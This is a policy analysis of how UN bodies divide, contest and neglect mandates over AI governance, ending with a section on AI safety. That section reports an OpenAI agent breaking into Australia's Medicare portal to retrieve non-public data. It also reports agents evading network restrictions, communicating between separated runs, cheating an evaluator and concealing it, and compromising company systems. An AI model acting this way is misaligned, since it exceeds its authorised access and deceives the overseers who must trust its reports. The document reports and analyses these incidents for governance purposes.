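Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and they apply to AI even though they don't mention it. If the police use facial recognition, the right to privacy applies just as it would to a wiretap. States must also protect people from abuse by companies, but companies have only a non-binding responsibility to respect rights. Committees of experts interpret the treaties as technology changes. In 2019, for example, the committee on children's rights encouraged states to include images of "non-existing children" in their laws against child abuse material. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination considers this directly relevant to synthetic images such as deepfakes. The committees can criticise a government but have few ways to make it change what it does, and they usually act after the harm has occurred.

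WHO has published voluntary guidance on the ethics of AI in health, on regulation, and on the evidence that makers of AI medical devices should gather during training and testing. Its constitution also lets its assembly adopt regulations on diagnostic procedures for international use, which bind every member that does not opt out. These could plausibly cover an AI system that reads X-rays. But WHO has used this power for only two subjects, the spread of disease and the classification of illnesses, so binding rules on medical AI would need an unusual degree of support.

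The World Intellectual Property Organization administers binding treaties on copyright and patents, and earns most of its income from fees for international applications. These treaties are relevant to AI because companies train models on copyrighted works and people want to own what the models produce. The treaties do not settle whether training needs permission or whether an invention made largely by AI can be patented. National courts and legislatures are deciding those questions separately.

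The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has the most complete set of powers, but only over aviation. Because states wrote its safety convention around a technology, its standards cover aircraft design, certification, operation and accident investigation. States must follow these standards or declare where they differ. In 2024, ICAO was still discussing how the convention applies to AI.

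### Reach at each stage

In the table, "binding" means an instrument binds the states that have accepted it, even if it was not written with AI in mind. "Voluntary" covers standards, guidance and recommendations. A dash means the body has no significant instrument for that stage. The entries describe what the rules cover, not how well anyone follows them.

Almost every binding entry in the table is limited to one sector or one kind of harm. A general model with no particular use yet is covered only by UNESCO's advice, the ITU's technical standards, and the Security Council's power to act in an emergency. The release column has the fewest entries, and no UN body except the Council could require the developer of such a model to show its test results before putting it on the market.

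| Body or rules | Development | Testing | Release | Use | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| ITU | Voluntary | Voluntary | – | Voluntary | Voluntary (environmental impact) |
| ILO | Binding (data workers' conditions) | – | – | Binding (workplaces) | Binding (employment policy) |
| Security Council | Could bind all states | Could bind all states | Could bind all states | Could bind all states | Could bind all states |
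| General Assembly, including the First Committee | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Weapons treaties and the laws of war | Binding (weapons) | Binding (weapons) | Binding (weapons) | Binding (weapons) | – |
| Human rights treaties | Binding (personal data) | – | – | Binding | Binding |
| WHO | Voluntary (health) | Voluntary (health) | Voluntary (health) | Voluntary (health) | Voluntary (health) |
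| Intellectual property treaties | Binding, but unsettled for training | – | – | – | Binding, but unsettled for AI's output |
| ICAO | Binding (aircraft) | Binding (aircraft) | Binding (aircraft) | Binding (aircraft) | Binding (aircraft) |

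## How have UN bodies coordinated and competed over AI since 2020?

Many UN bodies are entitled to work on some part of AI. In 2020 agency heads set up a working group to coordinate that work, as they had already done for water. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres sought new institutions, and some of the agencies objected.

### The Inter-Agency Working Group

The programme committee of the Chief Executives Board set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence in October 2020. The ITU and UNESCO lead it. More than 50 UN bodies belong to it, according to the ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. Members exchange information, try to keep their policies consistent and cooperate on training for governments.

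The group has mostly produced guidance and surveys. Its members helped draft ten principles for the ethical use of AI inside UN organisations, which the agency heads endorsed in 2022. They also helped draft the 2024 white paper that listed the UN's existing rules. Neither document required an agency to give up work or money. The group can point out that UNESCO, UNDP and the ITU all assess countries' readiness for AI, but it cannot order any of them to stop.

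In its sixth year the group became a standing mechanism, with the ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. Running it lets the two agencies see early what other UN bodies are doing. It also gave them grounds to claim a role in supporting any new AI body that states created, which helped them in 2025.

UN bodies reported 729 AI projects in 2024, up 80% from 406 in 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The ITU warned that agencies could duplicate one another's efforts without common principles and oversight. The project count does not measure duplication, since two agencies forecasting crop failures would add two to the total whether they served different farmers or did the same job twice. It does not measure scale either, as a translation tool in one office and a school programme in twenty countries would each count as one project. Agencies may also have reported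 more fully in 2024, or begun to describe older data work as AI.

Duplication appears to have become harder to spot, because comparing every project with every other would have meant checking about 82,000 pairs in 2023 and 265,000 in 2024. Measuring duplication would require a record of what each project does, for whom, where and with whose money. Participants in an ITU meeting in 2025 urged the UN to set up system-wide reporting on AI governance by 2026.

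### The dispute over new institutions

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, as his technology envoy in 2022. In the summer of 2023, he raised the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That October he set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of about 38 experts serving in a personal capacity, to recommend how the world should govern AI.

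*Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reports that the advisory body briefed governments on its ideas on 25 March 2024. The body wanted a scientific panel that would report every six months and warn of new risks, and a high-level group that would meet annually to discuss governance. It also proposed a forum outside the UN to harmonise technical standards, a partnership to share skills and technology with poorer countries, a fund starting at $10 billion, and a "small, agile" AI office in the UN Secretariat. It thought creating an agency like the one for atomic energy would be premature.

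Diplomats told Lynch that a turf war had broken out between Gill and agencies including the ITU and UNESCO, which argued that they already did what he was proposing. This account is second-hand, but the agencies' argument had some basis. The ITU had held an annual AI summit since 2017, UNESCO had an ethics text with near-universal support, and the working group already existed to coordinate them. But none of these provided an independent scientific assessment of AI, so their argument was weaker against the panel than against a new forum or office.

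The agencies' position suited the United States. In a confidential paper, US officials told other governments that it was premature to create any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" before states understood where existing agencies fell short. They suggested that the FAO could look at AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI in weather forecasting. They doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. Along with other delegations, they thought a UN policy forum might repeat the work of the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society. China took nearly the opposite view and wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with states in charge.

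It is sensible to look for gaps before creating institutions to fill them. But the US officials also wrote that they did not think the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI, an objection to the UN's role that has little to do with duplication. In 2024, US officials had cited the existing work of several agencies, including the ITU, as a reason not to create new ones. A US proposal in 2026, made under a different president, would have barred the ITU from work on AI governance. Because the government had changed, the proposal is poor evidence of what US officials wanted in 2024, but it does show how insecure the agencies' position was if it depended on American support.

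The UN AI Advisory Body argued in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that many UN entities touched on AI governance but that none covered it comprehensively, because their mandates were too specific. It also examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. This is a good argument for a forum open to every country, but it does not show that the forum needed a new office under the Secretary-General, since the ITU and UNESCO also have almost universal membership.

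### What states kept and what they dropped

States took up parts of the plan in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and settled the details of the panel and the dialogue in General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The table tracks six of the seven recommendations in the advisory body's final report and omits the one for a global framework on AI data.

| Proposal | What the Compact provided | Position by December 2026 |
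|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and reports on emerging risks | A panel | 40 members, one summary report a year and optional thematic briefs |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue | Up to two days a year, beside other UN meetings |
| AI standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to cooperate | A shared database from the ITU and two other standards bodies |
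| Network of training and research centres | Use of existing UN and other mechanisms | Guterres announced a capacity-building network in July 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | A request for options for voluntary finance | Guterres announced a fund in July 2026 |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal for a wider digital office | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, open since January 2025 |

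The fund shrank most, from a starting target of $10 billion in the March briefing to $100 million in a draft of the Compact dated a week later. In the final text, reproduced in the UN's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, states set no target and asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". He sent them a report in July 2025, a milestone marked as completed on *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks the Compact. A year later, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), he announced a Global Fund for AI at the first Dialogue, but governments don't have to pay into it.

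The advisory body had wanted a small unit, close to the Secretary-General, to act as the "glue" between the new AI bodies. States instead approved an office with a wider remit, covering all digital technologies, but built it from the staff and resources of Gill's existing one. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* described the office as having only a handful of secure posts and relying heavily on voluntary funding. The initiative wanted clear rules for vetting donors, since the office helps run both the panel and the dialogue. Without them, a company or government with an interest in the outcome could help pay for the staff who organise the discussion.

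States also scaled back the UN human rights office's role while negotiating the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*. After the 2026 Dialogue, civil society groups were still asking for adequate funding for the office's monitoring of AI-related harms, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

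### How the agencies got back into resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution for a scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Under their first draft, in March 2025, the Secretary-General would draw on the new digital office, the ITU and UNESCO for a secretariat, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In May they added a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, hear from the panel and help choose the people who appointed its members (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025)). The Plenary would have given governments a regular place to make decisions about AI, whereas UN-Water had no equivalent for water for most of its existence.

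The new draft in June dropped the plenary and no longer named any agency, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Global Partners Digital called the draft "a clear regression", mainly because it gave states more control over appointments to the panel and stakeholders less time in the dialogue. Later that month, in a third revision published by the UN (2025), the negotiators asked the Secretary-General to use the capacities of the Inter-Agency Working Group. The ITU and UNESCO run that group, so they regained a role without being named.

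The wording left Guterres and the agencies to work out who would do what. They formed a joint secretariat of the ITU, UNESCO, the digital office and the Secretary-General's executive office, with the ITU and UNESCO coordinating it for the first Dialogue (ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). This gave each side in the 2024 dispute a share. In the model of Herrera and colleagues, sole control lets a turf war start. States gave nobody that control, which may have made sharing easier. The second Dialogue is in New York, where the digital office is based, so the question of who coordinates could come up again.

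States argued more about what the Dialogue should produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) traced how the expected result changed:

1. The June draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious.
2. The July draft replaced this with a declaration that states would negotiate.
3. The final text asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas".

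The UN General Assembly's agreed text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), excludes military AI and tells the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources. It lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a subject but omits one of the advisory body's more practical ideas, that governments could use the dialogue to share information about AI incidents too serious for their own agencies to handle. States wrote the list, so rivalry between agencies cannot explain this omission.

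### The Scientific Panel

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the Panel's 40 seats. Members serve for three years, must disclose conflicts of interest and cannot work for the UN. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

The Panel released its preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This separates the Panel's task fairly clearly from the Dialogue's. Before its next annual report, the Panel plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how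 well existing governance instruments work.

The main overlap is with work outside the UN. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noticed that the two reports covered many of the same risks. By Landau's argument for redundancy, a second assessment could catch mistakes in the first, but it will catch fewer if both have the same chair and rely on the same research.

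### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, put the number of participants above 4,200. Far more governments took part than in any of the seven initiatives that the advisory body had examined.

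In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Legal scholars found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law. Few statements addressed in detail where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. The scholars thought access to the technology was the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

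The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
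- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives should fit together better.

Few governments would object to any of these, none of which sets out which UN body should do what. The fourth calls for "greater coherence and complementarity", which is close to the job the Inter-Agency Working Group has had since 2020. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij thought the Dialogue's universal membership gave it legitimacy but made it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Its co-chairs will have to try to get beyond that at the second session, on 3 and 4 May 2027.

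A third Dialogue is uncertain. The resolution calls for a Dialogue every year but fixes venues only for 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly may decide on the future of the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. In more than 500 of the written submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

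While the General Assembly's new bodies were preparing for Geneva, the ITU was assembling its own, the AI for Good Global Commission. The ITU launched it on 2 July 2026, and the members first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government, leaders of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is permanent vice-chair, and the ITU provides the secretariat.

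In the ITU's account, the Panel supplies evidence, governments discuss it in the Dialogue, and the Commission then helps to find "practical pathways" to wider access and greater trust (ITU). Marc Benioff, the Commission's co-chair, told Axios that the first meeting would look for areas where the group was uniquely placed to act, such as infrastructure, health, education, food security and disaster response (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026). This is plausible, because the head of a chip company can commit money or equipment at a small meeting, while an ambassador speaking to thousands of people usually cannot.

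The Commission's written scope is much wider, though. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* includes the concentration of computing power and data, the readiness of workers, transparency, accountability, and AI's effects on young people's learning and judgement. Most of these topics are also on the Dialogue's agenda, and some are on the Panel's. The ITU writes that the Commission will "complement" both but does not say which questions it will leave to them.

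Other critics object to who is missing from the Commission. In an open letter, campaigners and researchers complained that it had no members from civil society or universities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when AI harms those people. The governments of the United States and China are also absent, although American companies are well represented.

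The ITU modelled the Commission on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010. Stokel-Walker pointed out that a quarter of the world's population is still offline after fifteen years of that body's advocacy. As with UN-Water and the water goal, this is weak evidence about whether the body was effective, because an advisory group does not build networks itself.

### Are these bodies dividing the work or repeating it?

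The Panel has the strongest claim to be doing something new within the UN. The Dialogue's claim is less clear, because the ITU had already held a very similar event. In July 2025 it organised an "AI Governance Dialogue" with 53 UN entities, where ministers joined participants from around 170 countries (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). Less than seven weeks later, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ITU then suggested that the "Ten Pillars" from its own meeting could feed into the new one.

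This supports what the agencies argued in 2024. The new Dialogue adds a mandate from the General Assembly, a link to the Panel and a duty to seek common understandings among governments. These additions will matter little if the 2027 consultations produce nothing more specific than the four points of 2026.

It is too early to judge whether the Commission repeats the Dialogue's work. If the Commission's members pay for networks or computing power in countries that lack them, it will do something the Dialogue cannot. Another set of principles on trust would duplicate several that UNESCO and others have already written.

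So far, UN bodies have mainly added more meetings. In the week of 6 July, Geneva hosted the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit, the Commission's first meeting and the annual forum of the information society summit. Holding them together reduces travel costs for small delegations, but two or three officials cannot follow four programmes properly. The UN also has three interagency groups with a claim to coordinate AI: the AI working group, the older group on the information society and the newer one on digital technologies. The ITU helps to run all three. That may limit conflict between them, but it also gives the agency with the most AI activities to protect a large say in how the UN coordinates AI.

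There is some evidence that staff find the overlap tiring. Goel, Nilkanth and Singh (2025), in *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, reported "coordination fatigue" from overlapping mandates and scattered initiatives. They interviewed only three experts, one of them from a UN agency, so this is more a lead for further research than a finding. They recommended coordinating the agencies through a light framework rather than centralising the work. A participant in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the UN's most plausible role was as the conductor of an orchestra, although the UN lacks a conductor's authority to tell a player to stop.

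### A change of Secretary-General

Guterres, who pushed hardest for the new AI bodies, leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Security Council had held ten straw polls by early December without agreeing on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan, the head of UN Trade and Development, led the latest poll, but two permanent members, which can veto a candidate, opposed her. Some diplomats expect a caretaker if the deadlock continues into January.

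A gap in leadership at the top of the UN would affect the digital office more than the ITU and UNESCO, the other side of the old dispute. The digital office answers to the Secretary-General, and the fund, the training network and a child safety pledge that Guterres announced in July need someone to raise money and support for them. The heads of the ITU and UNESCO answer to their own members and can carry on as before. A new Secretary-General who cares less about AI, or who arrives only weeks before the May Dialogue, could leave the agencies with most of the work they claimed in 2024.

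## Does AI safety fall between the mandates?

Most of the AI work that UN agencies claimed in 2024 was on ethics, technical standards, training and conferences. AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from systems that fail, escape human control or are misused. Much of this work requires staff who can test models and access to models that have not been released. Each safety task needs different rights and resources, so a mandate gap may exist for some tasks but not others.

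### Five safety tasks

Before a model is released, testers check it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that it will ignore its instructions. They need computing power, specialist staff and usually more access to the model than a paying customer gets. The ITU has begun to standardise test methods, but it cannot make developers use them. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the staff, and both test frontier models through voluntary agreements with the major companies, according to PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*.

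Incident reports are useful only if they reach people who can act on them, including those a similar system might harm next. Several UN bodies could accept a report of an AI failure, but states have not told any of them to collect such reports.

A safety threshold is a level of danger at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. UNESCO, the ITU and the General Assembly could each recommend one, but in practice developers write their own, as 16 companies promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September 2026 that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without an outside body to judge the evidence, each company decides whether it has enough.

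Verification means checking that what a developer reports about its models and safeguards is true, which may require logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of OpenAI's incidents in 2026, but it has no legal power to make a company give it access.

In an emergency, someone has to shut a model down, cut it off from networks or warn the people at risk. The Security Council could order states to do this if no permanent member vetoed it, but the developer and its home government control the computers. In 2026, according to the PassBlue essay by former UNDP official Gabriel Accascina, an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the government let about a hundred American institutions use it. Accascina writes that the White House made both decisions, although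 the technology affects people everywhere.

| Task | UN bodies entitled to act | Who has the staff and access | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The ITU can standardise methods; only the Security Council could require tests | Developers, some national institutes, the EU's AI Office | Developers, with some voluntary government testing |
| Receiving and sharing incident reports | Several could accept reports; none has the job of collecting them | Developers and the organisations affected | Developers mostly choose whom to tell; the EU and California require some reports |
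| Setting safety thresholds | UNESCO, the ITU and the General Assembly can advise; the Security Council could bind | Developers and some national institutes | Developers, for their own models; EU law sets one for extra duties |
| Verifying developers' claims | Only the Security Council could compel access | Outsiders whom a developer invites; the EU's AI Office, for models sold in the EU | Invited evaluators, occasionally |
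| Responding to an emergency | The Security Council | Developers and their home governments | Developers and their home governments |

Most of these tasks fall within some UN body's mandate, at least to give advice, but no UN body has the staff and access to carry out any of them on a frontier model.

### The Medicare breach

One incident shows how the tasks depend on one another. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

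The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. On 19 June it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

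OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

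It therefore took about 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, at least 29 more before it wrote to Australia, and another nine inside the Australian government. A duty to report would have shortened only the second delay. Shortening the other two would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better and the Australian government to route its mail better.

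Australian law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the breach. Australia's rules on data breaches and critical infrastructure mostly put duties on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, which in this case did not know about the breach. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office. But the law mostly defines these by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably did not qualify.

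The European Union's rules come closest. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If the code applied here, the deadline would have been about 17 August, more than three weeks before the email to Services Australia. It is debatable whether it applied, because the agent was internal and the data was not personal. The report would have gone to the EU, and the code would not have guaranteed that the Australian government was told.

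No UN treaty or resolution required a report to anyone. Some UN bodies could nevertheless have received one:

- The ITU helps countries set up teams that respond to cyberattacks, but it does not run an incident desk for AI.
- The Office on Drugs and Crime helps governments investigate cybercrime together. Most such crimes require intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in.
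- The Office for Disarmament Affairs manages a directory through which governments can contact one another about serious cyber incidents. A company cannot use it, so the US government would first have had to know.
- WHO receives reports of disease outbreaks and other health emergencies, a duty that does not stretch to a breached statistics site.
- The Security Council can hear from any UN member about a threat to peace, but this breach was too small to count as one.

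Instead, Australia took the matter up with the company. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He said it had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026).

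A UN incident office might not have made much difference in the Australian case. OpenAI knew whose portal it was, and Australia has a national cyber security centre that takes reports at any hour. But OpenAI emailed a tip-off address and called the matter a "security vulnerability", so the staff who read the email began by checking whether the weakness was real. With a shared definition of an AI incident, both sides might have recognised this as an intrusion that should go straight to the national authorities.

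The better argument for an international recipient is that other countries need the information too. If an incident is reported only to the Australian government, a health ministry in another country that runs similar software gets no warning, and does not learn that agents given a harmless research task have started breaking into databases.

### Evidence for a gap

Accascina's essay makes the broadest case that the UN has neglected safety. He argues that UN bodies work on the "demand side" of AI, meaning its uses and effects, and have no meaningful presence on the "supply side", where companies build, evaluate and release frontier models. He writes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that there is no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders.

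He slightly overstates the division. UNESCO's Recommendation on ethics covers research and design, and the ITU has published standards for testing foundation models. But developers are free to ignore these documents, so his point about staff and access holds. The EU is the main exception to his claim about multilateral bodies, since its AI Office acts for 27 countries.

The UN's Scientific Panel published more specific evidence on 21 September 2026 in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. A misaligned agent pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The Panel examined agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised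 parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research.

The Panel's most useful finding on mandates is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A national institute that excels at testing can still miss a pattern if the relevant failures happened at companies in other countries. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot described a second set of incidents, in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission, and wrote that it would be naive to think governments knew of every case.

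The Panel's mandate does not let it prescribe policy in response to such findings, so it described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Panel raised the possibility that AI safety now concerns collective security and not just how companies govern themselves. The Security Council handles collective security, and the Panel has no formal role there.

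Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated the incident mainly as a technical puzzle about models, when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and neglected ordinary corporate liability. If they are right, national courts and regulators should act first, because they already have the power to make companies pay for damage, and a new UN mandate matters less.

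The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the Panel also wrote that the immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious worry was that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Liability may deter that only if somebody finds out. It also works poorly across borders. Australia would find it hard to sue over a breach that it did not know about and that, as far as OpenAI could tell, exposed no personal data.

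### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the brief, the Security Council held a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI before, including at a meeting the United States convened in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Joris de Mooij explained in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that the 2026 meeting was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

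France, which held the Council's presidency, had to explain why the subject belonged there, and argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Liberia's ambassador agreed that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was the Council's business, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The objections were to international control itself, and no state seems to have argued that the subject belonged to another UN body.

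The company heads asked for more international action than the American government would accept. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed ways for states to assess frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

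White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has set up in Shanghai and describes as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. None of this included an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. China risks little by favouring a strong UN role while the United States is certain to oppose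 one.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and work by consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Three of the five permanent members therefore offered little prospect of binding rules with outside checks, though their stated positions differed widely. Britain, a fourth permanent member, plans to seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027, rather than through the Council. The meeting was a briefing, a format for hearing experts and making speeches.

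### Who already does some of the work

A task may be covered even if no UN body does it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks that countries should handle AI governance nationally where they can, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. She gave incident monitoring as her example in an interview for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On her view, it might be sensible for the UN to leave model testing to national governments.

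The British and American institutes are the best evidence for that view. They have the necessary specialists, and developers give them access because, as Accascina observes, the tests give companies a credential they can cite. Institutes from nine countries and the EU started an international network in November 2024 to compare and improve their methods. China is not a member, and most developing countries have no institute that could join.

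The network also does not yet warn its members of incidents. Australia was a founding member, but its AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare breach only after its own government had taken nine days to pass the news along. Another weakness is that companies can stop cooperating with voluntary testing. A test of the next public release also might not have covered the Medicare agent, which was an internal system.

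The EU has gone furthest in assigning the tasks to one institution. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand access to a model for its own tests, and can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market.

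These powers cover all five tasks, at least for models that companies sell in the EU. They are new, and the Commission has not yet shown that it will use the strongest ones against a major American developer. People outside the EU may benefit if companies apply the same safeguards everywhere, but they cannot call on the AI Office to protect them.

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to deal with AI incidents between themselves. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a possible "notification mechanism", according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. By 8 October de Mooij was writing about a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. Such an arrangement could help in a crisis, since most of the leading developers are in the two countries and each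 government might otherwise mistake a runaway agent for an attack by the other. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI did not recognise the Medicare breach for weeks. A deal between two countries also does not oblige either of them to notify a third.

Within the UN, the ITU's new group on trust and identity for AI agents comes closest to safety work. Its planned work on agents' records could help investigators after a breach. Identity checks are less useful against an agent that avoids them, and the Medicare agent got in without an account or password. ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin has argued that standards can turn broad promises on AI safety into practical requirements. Standards can do this if a law or a customer makes developers follow them.

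### Divided mandates or refused access?

Safety work may be missing from the UN because governments split AI among agencies for ethics, telecommunications, labour and security, which left AI models themselves outside every agency's mandate. Another possible reason is that the states and companies that control frontier AI do not want outsiders involved.

If divided mandates cause the gap, developers and governments should be willing to share information or access but have no suitable body to share it with. Different UN bodies should each be responsible for parts of the task that would be useful if combined. The gap should be smaller where one body has clear authority, and naming a lead agency should help even without new powers.

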